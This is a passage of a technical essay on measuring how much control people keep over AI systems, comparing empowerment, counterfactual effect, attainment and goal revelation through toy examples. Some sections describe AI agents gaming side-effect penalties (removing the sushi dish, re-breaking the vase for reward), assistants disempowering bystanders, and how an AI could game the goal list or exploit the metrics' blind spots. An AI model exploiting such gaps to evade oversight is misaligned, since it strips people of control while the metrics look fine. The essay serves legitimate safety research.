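Half the time, in other words, the plan reveals exactly which of seven buttons the person pressed, and half the time it reveals nothing. Using button 5 as well would lower the figure, because an observer who saw plan 5 could no longer tell a press of 5 from a replacement. (The result matches the earlier one for a person who forms an intention and then defers half the time, since the equations are the same.)

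Counting outcomes also requires deciding whether to hold the AI's behaviour fixed. If we count every plan that some combination of a press and an AI action could produce, the answer is eight at every value of $q$. It is eight even when $q = 1$ and the person has no options, because the gatekeeper could have let the press through. If we count only the plans that can occur under the gatekeeper's actual rule, we get the right answer of one plan when $q = 1$. But if the gatekeeper replaces 99 presses in 100, the count is still eight, although the person has only about 0.03 bits.

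### Choosing the AI's behaviour

Any figure for what a person can do assumes something about what the AI will do. Oberman argues that once some of a person's behaviour follows an adviser's advice, the futures that person can bring about are undefined until someone specifies the adviser's messages.

If a gatekeeper actually replaces one press in ten, the person's empowerment can be anything from 0 to 3 bits, depending on which behaviour we hold fixed.

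| AI behaviour held fixed | Person's empowerment | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: replaces one press in ten | 2.56 bits | What the person can do with the AI as it behaves |
| Obedient: never replaces | 3 bits | What they could do if the AI cooperated |
| Random: tosses a coin between obeying and replacing | 1.40 bits | What they could do if the AI had no aims |
| Random: runs any of the eight plans | 0 bits | The same, with a different list of AI actions |
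| Worst case: always replaces | 0 bits | What they could do against a hostile AI |

The figure for an obedient gatekeeper measures the equipment. It would be 3 bits even for a gatekeeper that replaced every press, so it cannot show that anyone has lost control. Assuming the worst case, as guaranteed value does, has the opposite problem, because it gives 0 bits for any gatekeeper able to replace every press, however rarely it does so.

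The result for a random AI depends on how we list its actions, so assuming one is not a neutral compromise. If the AI picks at random between "obey" and "replace", half the button presses take effect. If it picks at random among the eight plans, its choice doesn't depend on the button.

The remaining option is to hold the AI's actual behaviour fixed, which seems right if the question is who has control now. As with but-for dependence, "behaviour" has to mean the AI's policy, not its output on one occasion. The policy is harder to find out than the output because it includes what the AI would do after presses that nobody has made. If someone presses only 3 for a year, we can't learn from the records what would happen if they pressed 4.

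Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, hold the actual policy fixed. They want AI systems to pursue human power as a goal, and they measure it through attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. They calculate attainment with the AI's policy in place, raise it to a power above 1 (they suggest squaring it), add up the results over all the goals a person might have, and take the logarithm. Suppose the possible goals are the eight plans, and ignore a discount that they apply for delay. With a gatekeeper that replaces half the presses, attainment is 1 for plan 5 and 0.5 for each of the others, so the person's power is

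$$\log_2\left(1 + 7 \times 0.5^2\right) \approx 1.46 \text{ bits}$$

This is close to the empowerment of 1.40 bits, and the two measures are equal when the gatekeeper always obeys (3 bits) or always replaces (0 bits). *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explicitly conditions on the AI's policy in its notation. The person's goal varies, one hypothetical goal at a time, while the AI's policy stays the same and does not depend on the goal.

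Fixing the policy still leaves open what the person knows about it. Suppose a gatekeeper always runs the next plan along, so that button 3 runs plan 4 and button 8 runs plan 1. Empowerment is still 3 bits, because each button runs a different plan and the maximisation assumes someone who uses the buttons as well as possible. But a person who trusts the labels never gets the plan they want, so their attainment is 0 for all eight plans. Heitzig and Potham do not assume that people respond optimally to the AI's policy, which people can't observe. Their model of the person can include adapting to what the AI has already done, and if someone noticed the pattern after a few presses, their attainment would recover.

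### Choosing the baseline

Counterfactual measures require a similar choice, because the AI's effect depends on what we suppose would have happened otherwise. If the gatekeeper still replaces one press in ten and the person presses 3, plan 3 has a probability of 0.9 and plan 5 a probability of 0.1. The counterfactual effect of the person's press is 0.9, whichever other button we compare it with.

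The obvious baselines for the AI give three different results. If the person could have carried out the plan alone, plan 3 would have happened for certain, and the AI's effect is 0.1. If the AI has a default setting that runs plan 5 regardless of the button, its effect relative to that default is 0.9. If the baseline is the AI's absence, and nothing else can run a plan, no plan would have happened and the AI's effect is 1.

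The choice of baseline therefore reverses which of them has more control, even though the AI behaves the same way in both cases. The AI's effect is 0.1 when compared with the person acting alone and 1 when compared with the AI's absence, while the person's effect is 0.9 either way. The first comparison isolates the AI's interference. The second also counts the fact that the AI runs the plan at all, so a perfectly obedient AI would get the maximum score too, as would the electricity supply. The person acting alone is usually the better baseline for deciding whether an AI has taken control from someone, provided that the person could have done the task.

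"Acting alone" can mean different things. Oberman measures the adviser's power against what the person would do by default, but measures the person's loss against the best they could have attained without the adviser. Both baselines use the person's abilities at the start, which he lists as a limitation because unassisted skill fades with disuse. Suppose a driver finds a good route on 90% of days both before buying a navigator and while using it, but after a year would find one on only 50% of days without it. The navigator's effect on how often they find a good route is zero compared with the driver a year ago, but 0.4 compared with the driver who switches it off today. The first comparison misses the driver's dependence on the navigator, and the second could make the navigator look helpful for meeting a need it created.

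### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid unwanted side effects have also had to choose baselines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained simple agents to do a task, penalised them for moving the world away from a baseline, and found that a poor baseline gave the agents bad incentives.

In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the person eating the sushi counts as a change. Under two of the three penalties, the agent interfered with the person's choice by taking the dish off the belt to keep its own measured impact low.

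The alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. Another test shows the problem with this comparison. A vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, under several versions of the penalty the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

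Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The agents did neither of these things under the stepwise baseline. But this baseline still depends on what doing nothing would lead to. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the penalty would not discourage it from spilling coffee in the car. As Flo notes in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a stepwise baseline also gives the AI no reason to prevent delayed harm it has already set in motion, because that harm is now part of what would happen if the AI did nothing.

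### Why reachability can miss a loss of control

The penalty that Krakovna and colleagues propose is based on reachability, meaning how easily the agent can get the world from one state to another. If $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ the baseline state and $R(x;s)$ the reachability of state $s$ from state $x$, relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

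In the simplest version, without a discount for delay, $R$ is the highest probability of ever reaching the state under any policy the agent could follow. This measure fails for the gatekeeper because an AI that replaces every press could still run any of the eight plans if it followed a different policy, so no plan has become less reachable and $d$ is 0. Heitzig and Potham make a related criticism, that such measures capture what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, not what a human can do.

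Yang and colleagues use mutual information partly because a state can remain accessible through other agents or outside forces, even when a person's own actions have little influence on whether it happens. An assistant that weakened this influence without making any state unreachable would leave the reachability measures unchanged.

The objection is right about the measures as their designers defined them, but not about reachability in general, because we can calculate $R$ for the person with the gatekeeper's policy fixed. For a single press, a gatekeeper that replaces half the presses reduces the reachability of seven plans from 1 to 0.5, so relative reachability is 3.5/8, or about 0.44. If it replaces them all, relative reachability is 7/8. Heitzig and Potham's attainment works in much this way, and they describe it as partly a reachability measure. The fix is limited because a person who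 can keep pressing will eventually get plan 3 from a gatekeeper that replaces half the presses, so a measure of whether they can ever reach it goes back to 1.

Empowerment can stay the same when a person loses an option and gains a different one, whereas relative reachability counts the loss. Suppose the AI deletes plan 3 from the machine and puts a new plan 9 on its button. The person still has eight buttons with eight distinct results, so they still have 3 bits of empowerment. Relative reachability, averaged over the nine plans, registers a loss of 1/9. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with the conveyor belt. If an agent replaced the sushi with a vase, the vase would break at the end of the belt. Empowerment might not change, in which case a penalty for reducing it would not count the broken vase.

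### Measuring what a bystander loses

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grid worlds, to study how helping one person affects another. Each world contains a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals, and each time one of them reaches a goal, another appears elsewhere. Walls and boxes block their way. In some versions the assistant has a body and can push, or push and pull, the boxes next to it. In others it has no body and can move any box on the grid, and it may also be able to freeze the bystander. The assistant learns by trial and error, while the two simulated humans follow fixed path-planning rules.

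In symbols, the assistant disempowers the bystander relative to a reference assistant if

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the learned policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $J_B$ adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over a run, with later steps discounted. Yang and colleagues prove that the assistant disempowers the bystander if it favours actions that help the user at the bystander's expense often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere. The typical case is pushing a box into a corridor that the bystander needs.

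The paper compares an assistant that tries to maximise the user's effective empowerment, without knowing anyone's goals, with one that helps the user reach a goal it knows. Depending on the objective and on what the assistant could do, between 27% and 96% of the generated environments showed disempowerment. (These figures are from the current version of the paper. An earlier version, which used hand-designed layouts and four objectives, gives different results.) The rate changed a great deal between objectives even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always cause more disempowerment. So the outcome depends on the assistant's policy as well as the layout.

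The range is weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. The program that generates the layouts first boxes the user in, then keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore has a lot to gain from moving boxes, and the bystander has a clear route to lose. Any loss above zero, however small, also meets the definition.

Yang and colleagues also tried to protect the bystander by having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. They tested this on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the others. But the user reached fewer goals, so the objective protected the bystander partly by making the assistant less useful to the user.

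### What effective empowerment leaves out

Effective empowerment doesn't count an unused key, so it also doesn't fall when people lose options they weren't using. Suppose a person uses only buttons 1 to 4, equally often, and an AI disables buttons 5 to 8. Their empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2, but their effective empowerment stays at 2 bits. The AI has not disempowered them by Yang and colleagues' definition. The same would be true of a bystander who lost access to a fire exit they never use, even though that loss would matter to them.

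Yang and colleagues' procedure for estimating empowerment differs from their definition. It tries each of the bystander's possible first moves while the other agents move at random, then has every agent move at random for the remaining steps, and records where the bystander ends up. Because it tries every first move, it picks up some unused options. It also avoids a problem with the definition, under which a bystander who always takes the shortest path would have hardly any effective empowerment, because the state of the grid nearly determines its next move.

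But because the assistant now moves at random during each estimate, its learned policy affects the result only through the situation it has already created. The procedure can detect a corridor that the assistant has blocked, but not that the assistant would block it as soon as the bystander headed for it. At the panel, the same procedure would model a gatekeeper that always replaces the person's choice as one that obeys or replaces it with equal probability, and so would miss the complete loss of control.

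The choice of reference assistant can also reverse the result. Yang and colleagues suggest a random assistant as one possibility. At the panel, the person has 2.56 bits of empowerment with the gatekeeper that replaces one press in ten. Yang and colleagues' subtraction gives a gain of 1.15 bits relative to the coin-tossing gatekeeper but a loss of 0.44 bits relative to an obedient one, so the same gatekeeper empowers the person by the first comparison and disempowers them by the second. Since a random assistant on the grid may itself push boxes into people's way, an assistant could pass a test against it and still leave the bystander worse off than with no assistant.

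## What if the person's options do not touch what they care about?

So far, all eight plans have counted equally. Now suppose the plans are routes, with routes 1 to 4 leading to the coast and routes 5 to 8 to the mountains, and the person cares only about where they end up. An AI replaces the four mountain routes with four new roads to the coast. The person can no longer reach the mountains, but they still have 3 bits of empowerment because their eight buttons still have eight distinguishable results. A second AI lets the person choose the destination but always takes the same road to each. That leaves two distinguishable results, or 1 bit. The person therefore has more control under the first AI, as measured by empowerment.

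For someone who wants to go to the mountains, a counterfactual measure ranks the two AIs in the opposite order. With the original panel as the baseline, the first AI has an effect of 1 on the destination and the second has an effect of 0. This ranking depends on treating the destination as the outcome. If the outcome were the route, the second AI would also score 1 whenever it took a different mountain road from the one the person picked.

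Empowerment is designed to count even outcomes the person doesn't want. According to *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a system that seeks empowerment will look for the most controllable relations in the world "whether or not those outcomes are rewarding". The paper also gives the usual defence, that such relations are likely to be useful for many later goals.

Ji and colleagues prove a version of this defence. In a world with a finite number of states, the empowerment of a state sets a minimum on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward that it learns about only later. The proof assumes that the reward is equally likely to point in any direction, so no state or combination of states is more likely to matter than another. Without that assumption, an empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. In worlds with continuous states, adaptation can be arbitrarily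 small however high the empowerment is. The theorem is a good reason to value empowerment for a robot whose future tasks are completely unknown, but a weaker one for people, who are more likely to care about some things than others and whose concerns are partly known.

### Attainment and individual power

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead, and ask how likely a person would be to reach each one if they pursued it. A goal $g$ is a set of situations that the person might want, and its attainment from a situation $s$ is

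$$\mathrm{Att}_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if events have ended without } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Att}_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay, slightly below 1. The average over $s'$ keeps the AI's actual policy fixed and supposes that the person wants $g$, so attainment is partly counterfactual. (The examples below ignore the discount.)

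Individual power combines the attainments of all the goals the person might have:

$$\mathrm{Pow}(s) = \log_2 \sum_g \mathrm{Att}_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms, two of which largely determine its form. One requires reliable access to a few goals to be worth more than a fair chance at many, so the exponent $\zeta$ must be above 1. At their suggested value of 2, a person who can get either of two plans for certain has 1 bit of individual power, while a person who can get any of four plans half the time has 0 bits. The other axiom requires a person's powers over unrelated matters to add up, so the formula must use a logarithm.

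If the two destinations are the goals, the person has 1 bit of individual power at the original panel. The AI that removes the mountain routes reduces this to 0 bits, because the person can then reach only the coast. The AI that chooses the road leaves it at 1 bit.

Attainment also depends on how well the person uses their options. Heitzig and Potham consider someone who chooses from a menu and sometimes slips. Suppose this person is nine times as likely to press the button they want as any other particular button. With eight buttons, they get the right plan 9 times in 16, and their individual power is 1.34 bits, the highest it gets for any number of buttons. With 64 buttons, each running a different plan, they get the right one only 1 time in 8, and their individual power is 0 bits. Their empowerment rises from 3 bits to 6, because the maximisation is done as if the person never slips.

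### What an observer could learn about the goal

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig place a third quantity between these two. They imagine an observer who knows the $N$ goals a person might have, thinks them equally likely, and then watches the whole course of events, $\xi$. Goal revelation is the average amount that the observer learns about the person's goal, $G$:

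$$I(G;\xi) = \log_2 N - \mathrm{Ent}(G \mid \xi)$$

If the goals are the eight plans and the AI is obedient, the plan that runs identifies the goal, so revelation is 3 bits. If the gatekeeper replaces half of all presses with plan 5, revelation is 1.34 bits, because an observer who sees plan 5 can't tell whether the person wanted it.

Revelation can fall short of its maximum for two reasons. Different behaviour can lead to events that look the same, as in the gatekeeper example, and people with different goals may behave in the same way. If a hundred possible goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the person's goal.

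### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use two small examples to separate the three quantities. In the first, a person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it and wants to enter a particular one. There is also a board of seven on–off switches that affect nothing else. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The AI can either block the rooms and leave the switches working, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

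When the rooms are blocked, trying to enter one has the same result as waiting. Each step then has eight distinguishable results, one for each switch and one for no change. Over three steps this gives $8^3 = 512$ possible courses of events. Nothing is random, so the person's empowerment is $\log_2 512$, which is 9 bits.

When the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four at step 1, 2 or 3, and then stays there. That gives twelve possible courses of events, plus a thirteenth in which the person never enters a room, so the empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits.

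| | Rooms blocked, switches working | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Attainment of each room | 0 | 1 |

An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would block every room. This holds whether we count whole courses of events or only the possible states after the third step. After that step, the switches can be in 64 settings (6 bits), while the person with open rooms can be in five places (2.32 bits).

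The particular numbers don't matter much either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board has the higher empowerment whenever the switches outnumber the goals, and that the margin grows without limit as switches or steps are added. People have few goals compared with the number of details they could alter. In the paper's example, they care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. More detail and more time can keep raising empowerment, but if a person has four possible goals, an observer can never learn more than 2 bits about which one they have. The person could use the switches to signal which room they wanted, and the observer might then learn the full 2 bits, but the rooms would still be blocked.

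Effective empowerment does better in this example. Someone who wants to enter each room equally often, and only ever tries to enter rooms, scores 0 bits when the rooms are blocked and 2 bits when they are open. The measure goes wrong if the person gives up on the rooms and starts playing with the switches, because their score could then rise as high as 9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend their criticism to assistants trained on this kind of influence, but their proof covers only the maximal version.

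A counterfactual comparison would also detect the blocked rooms. If the baseline is the AI that opens them, the AI that blocks them has an effect of 1 on anyone who tries to enter a room.

### The rewired interface

The second example has two goals, A and B. With a working interface, a person who pursues either goal reaches it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, nothing useful happens, and the failure looks the same whichever goal they had. With the connections swapped, a person who pursues either goal gets the other one 90% of the time.

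An observer learns the same amount in both cases, although an observer of the swapped interface has to read A as a sign of B. Nine times in ten the result identifies the person's goal, which gives 1 bit, and one time in ten it gives no information, so the average is 0.9 bits.

| | Working | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual effect of pursuing A against a baseline of pursuing B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
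| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Attainment of each goal | 0.9 | 0 |

Here the person's counterfactual effect and their empowerment agree, but neither detects the problem. The person influences the result as much as before but never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a measure stays the same when one relabels the goals, attainment may be 0 however high the measure is. One can still detect the swap by measuring the AI's counterfactual effect, comparing the swapped interface with the working one. For a person pursuing A, that effect is 0.9.

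The example assumes that the person keeps acting as they would if the interface worked. Someone who figured out the pattern could compensate for it, as they could with the panel that always runs the next plan along.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) met this problem in *First Contact*, where they wanted to train an interface to turn a user's signals into actions without knowing what the user is trying to do. They point out that if a keyboard's keys are shuffled, each key still types its own character, so the user's influence over the text is unchanged, although typing becomes much harder. To address this, they add a second term, the mutual information between the current situation and the user's command. They assume that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, and if so, this term falls when the keys are shuffled.

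Reddy and colleagues tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze interfaces to type, control simulated robots and play video games. Its rank correlation with task success averaged 0.43, and in each of the five kinds of task, the interface with the highest score also had the highest success. They then used the score to train an interface for 12 people with a distorted mouse. In under half an hour, the trained interface let them reach targets faster than a random one did. So the score is useful for choosing between interfaces, but only to the extent that a bad interface makes people hesitate or try things at random, because someone who confidently presses the wrong key gets the same score as someone who presses the right one.

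### How the measures are ordered

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the quantities in a chain of inequalities:

$$B \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(H \to \xi) \;\le\; E_H$$

A floor $B$ calculated from individual power is no higher than goal revelation. Goal revelation is no higher than the information that the person's actual behaviour sends into the world, which is no higher than their empowerment. All four are totals over a fixed number of steps, with the AI's policy held fixed. This version of empowerment also lets the person react to events as they happen.

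The right-hand inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way the person could behave, and their actual behaviour is one of those ways.

The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through what the person does, so events can't carry more information about the goal than the actions pass on. The arrow marks directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. It measures how much the person's actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next state, given the earlier states, and adds this up over all steps. Ordinary mutual information would overstate a person's influence here. If someone opens an umbrella whenever it rains, their actions and the weather share information, but the directed information from umbrella to weather is 0 bits.

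For the floor, suppose that no course of events can satisfy two goals at once. The observer can then guess the goal by looking at which one the person reached. If people usually reach the goal they pursue, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain for a given rate of wrong guesses. With $h(e)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability $e$, the floor is

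$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{\mathrm{Pow}}}{N}$$

or 0 if $e$ is above the error rate of random guessing. The quantity $e$ is an upper limit on the observer's error rate, because $2^{\mathrm{Pow}}/N$ is at most the average attainment.

The gatekeeper that replaces half the presses gives a complete example. Individual power is 1.46 bits, which makes $e$ about 0.66 and the floor 0.23 bits. Revelation and the information that the person's behaviour sends are equal, at 1.34 bits, because a person who always presses the button for their goal adds no variation of their own. Empowerment is slightly higher, at 1.40 bits, because someone using the buttons only to send information would never press 5, while a person with goals sometimes wants plan 5. Individual power is higher than empowerment here, so it could not replace the floor in the chain. The floor is loose,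 partly because squaring gives uncertain attainments less weight. With an exponent of 1, it would be 0.78 bits.

The chain doesn't hold in the other direction. The toggle board has 9 bits of empowerment but no revelation, and the swapped interface has 0.9 bits of revelation but no attainment. So a person who can attain their goals must have some influence, but a person with influence may not be able to attain their goals. Raising individual power raises the lower bound on revelation, but it doesn't always raise revelation itself, which may already have been well above that bound.

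The paper discloses that the AI model Claude did the derivations, wrote the code and drafted the text under one author's direction. The two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### Estimating revelation from records

Attainment involves goals that a person may never have pursued, so nobody can read it off a log of what happened. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second floor for use with deployed systems, which also allows goals to overlap. It needs two figures. One is $p$, how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing, and the other is $q$, how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random. Revelation is then at least

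$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose people at the eight-plan panel get the plan they want 90% of the time, and exactly one plan runs each time. Then $p$ is 0.9, $q$ is 1/8 and the floor is 2.25 bits. At the panel that always runs the plan after the one selected, $p$ is 0 for people who trust the labels, but the floor is still 0.19 bits, because failing every time also provides some information about the goal.

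The calculation requires a record of what each person was trying to do and whether they managed it. Those records already give the success rate $p$, which is more relevant to control than the floor is. But the success rate can miss a loss of options. Suppose three of the four rooms are permanently blocked, and people learn to want only the fourth. They now succeed every time. Individual power reflects this loss because it covers goals that people have stopped pursuing. Their attainment is 0 for three rooms and 1 for the other, so their individual power is 0 bits, down from 2 bits when all the rooms were open.

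### How often the measures agree in random environments

The toggle board and the swapped interface show that the measures can disagree completely, but they are extreme cases built to show this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examined more ordinary cases by generating 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In each state the person makes a single choice among 8 actions, and each action leads to one of 5 outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. The person's goal is one of these outcomes, and they always take the action most likely to produce it.

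The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The researchers then ranked the 50 states in each environment by each measure and compared the rankings.

| Measures compared | Mean rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% of environments |
| Revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% of environments |
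| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau. A value of 0.75 means that empowerment and revelation put two states from the same environment in the same order about seven times in eight. In these environments the floor always ranks states in the same order as individual power, so the lower two rows also show how individual power compares with the other measures.

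Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state much more often than chance would predict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken this agreement to a coin flip, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. Disagreements were usually narrow, and the state with the most revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement weakened as the environments grew, from a correlation of 0.86 with 3 outcomes and 4 actions to 0.70 with 8 outcomes and 12 actions.

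The researchers say this set-up favours agreement because it leaves out both mechanisms in their examples. Every outcome is a possible goal, so there is nothing like the switches, which a person can control but has no reason to want. Nothing changes the connection between what the person pursues and what they get, either. Adding either mechanism could reduce agreement to zero. The simulated person also knows all the probabilities and never makes a mistake, which removes another source of disagreement.

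This simulation compares different measures of the person's power, rather than comparing empowerment with the AI's counterfactual effect. The outcome probabilities already include whatever the AI does, and the researchers did not calculate what would have happened without it, so the 57.8% figure can't be used to estimate how often the two families of measure disagree about who is in control.

### Choosing a narrower outcome

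Someone defending empowerment could reply that the toggle board only shows that switch positions are a bad choice of outcome. If the outcome is the room the person ends up in, empowerment is 0 bits when the rooms are blocked and 2.32 bits when they are open, because the person can end up in any of four rooms or in none. If the outcome of the journey is the destination, the AI that removed the mountain routes leaves the person with 0 bits and the one that chose the road leaves them with 1 bit. With these outcomes, empowerment ranks both pairs correctly.

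This reply is right about the toggle board. The modeller has always decided which outcomes count as distinct, as with the robot whose empowerment rose when it could see a box. But a narrower outcome doesn't help with the swapped interface, where the outcome is already just A, B or failure and empowerment is 0.9 bits with either wiring. Empowerment depends on how reliably different actions lead to different results, not on whether each result is the one the person wanted.

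Narrowing the outcome also gives up much of empowerment's appeal, which is that one can calculate it without knowing what anyone wants. To choose the destination as the outcome, someone has to know that the person cares about the destination and is indifferent between roads. If that is wrong because one of the mountain roads is dangerous, the measure will miss an AI that always takes that road.

### Choosing the goals

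Attainment has the same difficulty, which is easier to see because somebody has to list the goals. Suppose the list has 60 goals for a trip to the coast, one for each minute of the hour in which the person might arrive, but only one for a trip to the mountains. If the person can attain all 61, their individual power is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits. Closing the road to the mountains reduces it to $\log_2 60$, or 5.91 bits. If the list had one goal for each destination, the same closure would reduce it from 1 bit to 0.

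Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals is open to distortion and manipulation, and they mention this problem of dividing some goals more finely than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI system rewarded for individual power could game the choice, but they leave that failure and a possible fix to a companion paper. The risk is greatest when a system's developer also writes the list of goals that others will use to judge it.

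As one alternative, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the goals. But this brings back the problem of the toggle board. With the rooms blocked, the person can attain 64 different settings of the switches, which gives them 6 bits of individual power. With the rooms open, they can attain only five states, which gives them 2.32 bits. Empowerment over the final state has the same values. For worlds in which different histories can lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham would count each course of events as a goal, which also favours the board.

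Another possibility is to weight the goals by how likely people are to have them. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives all goals equal weight, but they mention that an AI system with beliefs about people's actual goals could use those beliefs as weights. The switches and the minute-by-minute arrival times would then count for less. But unusual goals would also count for less, so an AI could block something that only a few people want without lowering its score much.

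Plain empowerment also involves a choice, because it treats every distinguishable outcome as equally important, so the need to choose goals and weights is no reason to go back to it. Counterfactual measures require a choice too, since the size of an effect depends on the outcome measured. Some conclusions don't depend on the details of the list. For example, the AI that blocks the rooms does worse on any list containing only rooms, whatever the weights. One can also report the attainment of each goal separately instead of adding them up, so that a fall from 1 to 0 for the mountains is visible even beside 60 goals for the coast. But this doesn't reveal losses on goals that nobody thought to include.

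## How can an agent have a large effect but few options?

Suppose an AI system operates a dam above a town. It can leave the gate shut or open it, which floods the town. One resident has four ornaments on a shelf and can turn each to face the room or the wall, so there are 16 possible arrangements. The outcome is the state of the whole valley, including the shelf.

The AI can bring about two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The resident can bring about 16, as long as the AI keeps the gate shut, so theirs is 4 bits. By this measure, the resident has more control over the valley than the AI does.

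The resident's lead over the AI becomes a tie when we measure counterfactual effect. Opening the gate has an effect of 1 against a baseline of leaving it shut, and so does turning one ornament round against a baseline of leaving it alone.

### Why two actions give at most one bit

No consequence, however terrible, could raise the AI's score above 1 bit. Let $A$ be an action that an agent chooses from $n$ possibilities. Because mutual information is symmetric, we can calculate it from the uncertainty about the action:

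$$I(A;Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(A) - \mathrm{Ent}(A \mid Y) \;\le\; \mathrm{Ent}(A) \;\le\; \log_2 n$$

The first inequality holds because the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the outcome can't be negative. The second holds because uncertainty about which of $n$ actions an agent takes is greatest, at $\log_2 n$, when all are equally likely. Both are true for every way of choosing between the actions, including the one that maximises the mutual information, so one-step empowerment is at most $\log_2 n$, whatever the actions do. Over $T$ steps with the same $n$ actions at each, the limit is $T\log_2 n$, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state for an agent that can react to events between steps.

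Describing the flood in more detail doesn't increase the AI's empowerment. Suppose the model also records the water's path through the town, and the weather determines which of 1,024 equally likely paths it takes. If the AI opens the gate half the time, the outcome has 6 bits of entropy. Whether there is a flood accounts for 1 bit. The path accounts for the other 5, because it has 10 bits of entropy when there is a flood, which is half the time. Knowing the AI's action removes only the first bit, so the AI still has 1 bit of empowerment. The number of reachable outcomes, however, rises from 2 to 1,025, because it includes differences that the weather makes.

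Extra detail raises empowerment only when it distinguishes the results of different actions, as it did for the robot that could see the box it pushed.

### Switches and dials

The resident has what philosophers of biology call causal specificity, and the AI lacks it. A cause is *specific* if many different changes to it produce many different changes in its effect. Kenneth Waters used this idea in 2007 to explain why biologists single out DNA among the many causes involved when a cell makes RNA. Ferreira Ruiz (2021) sets out Waters's argument in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for in Philosophy of Biology?* Changing the sequence of the DNA changes the sequence of the RNA in many different ways. Changes to RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, only slow the process down or stop it.

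James Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, ties specificity to the ideal of one cause for one effect. In his radio example, the on/off switch determines whether a station plays, and the tuning dial determines which one. The dam gate is like the switch, and the shelf of ornaments is like the dial. Empowerment is higher for dial-like control, whereas a but-for test treats both kinds alike.

Oddly, a switch meets Woodward's ideal perfectly, because each position has one result and each result has one position. Ferreira Ruiz argues that specificity has two independent components, connectedness and repertoire. Connectedness is roughly how closely the states of the cause match the states of the effect, and repertoire is roughly how many states there are to match. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, also finds that "specificity" covers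 at least two concepts, and thinks that information measures have mostly captured only one of them. His alternative, variation of information, adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. The total is 0 bits for both the gate and the shelf, since both are perfectly connected. The resident therefore leads the AI only because the resident has a larger repertoire.

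You can't tell from a score in bits which component produced it. If a cat disturbs the shelf so that every choice leaves eight arrangements equally likely, the resident has at most 1 bit, no more than the AI has with a switch that always works.

### How finely to describe an action

The limit of $\log_2 n$ depends on what the modeller counts as a separate action. *Expanding the causal menu* describes the knob of a gas stove first as on or off, and then as having eight positions from 0° to 315°. If each position gives a different flame, the second description raises the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 3, although the stove is the same.

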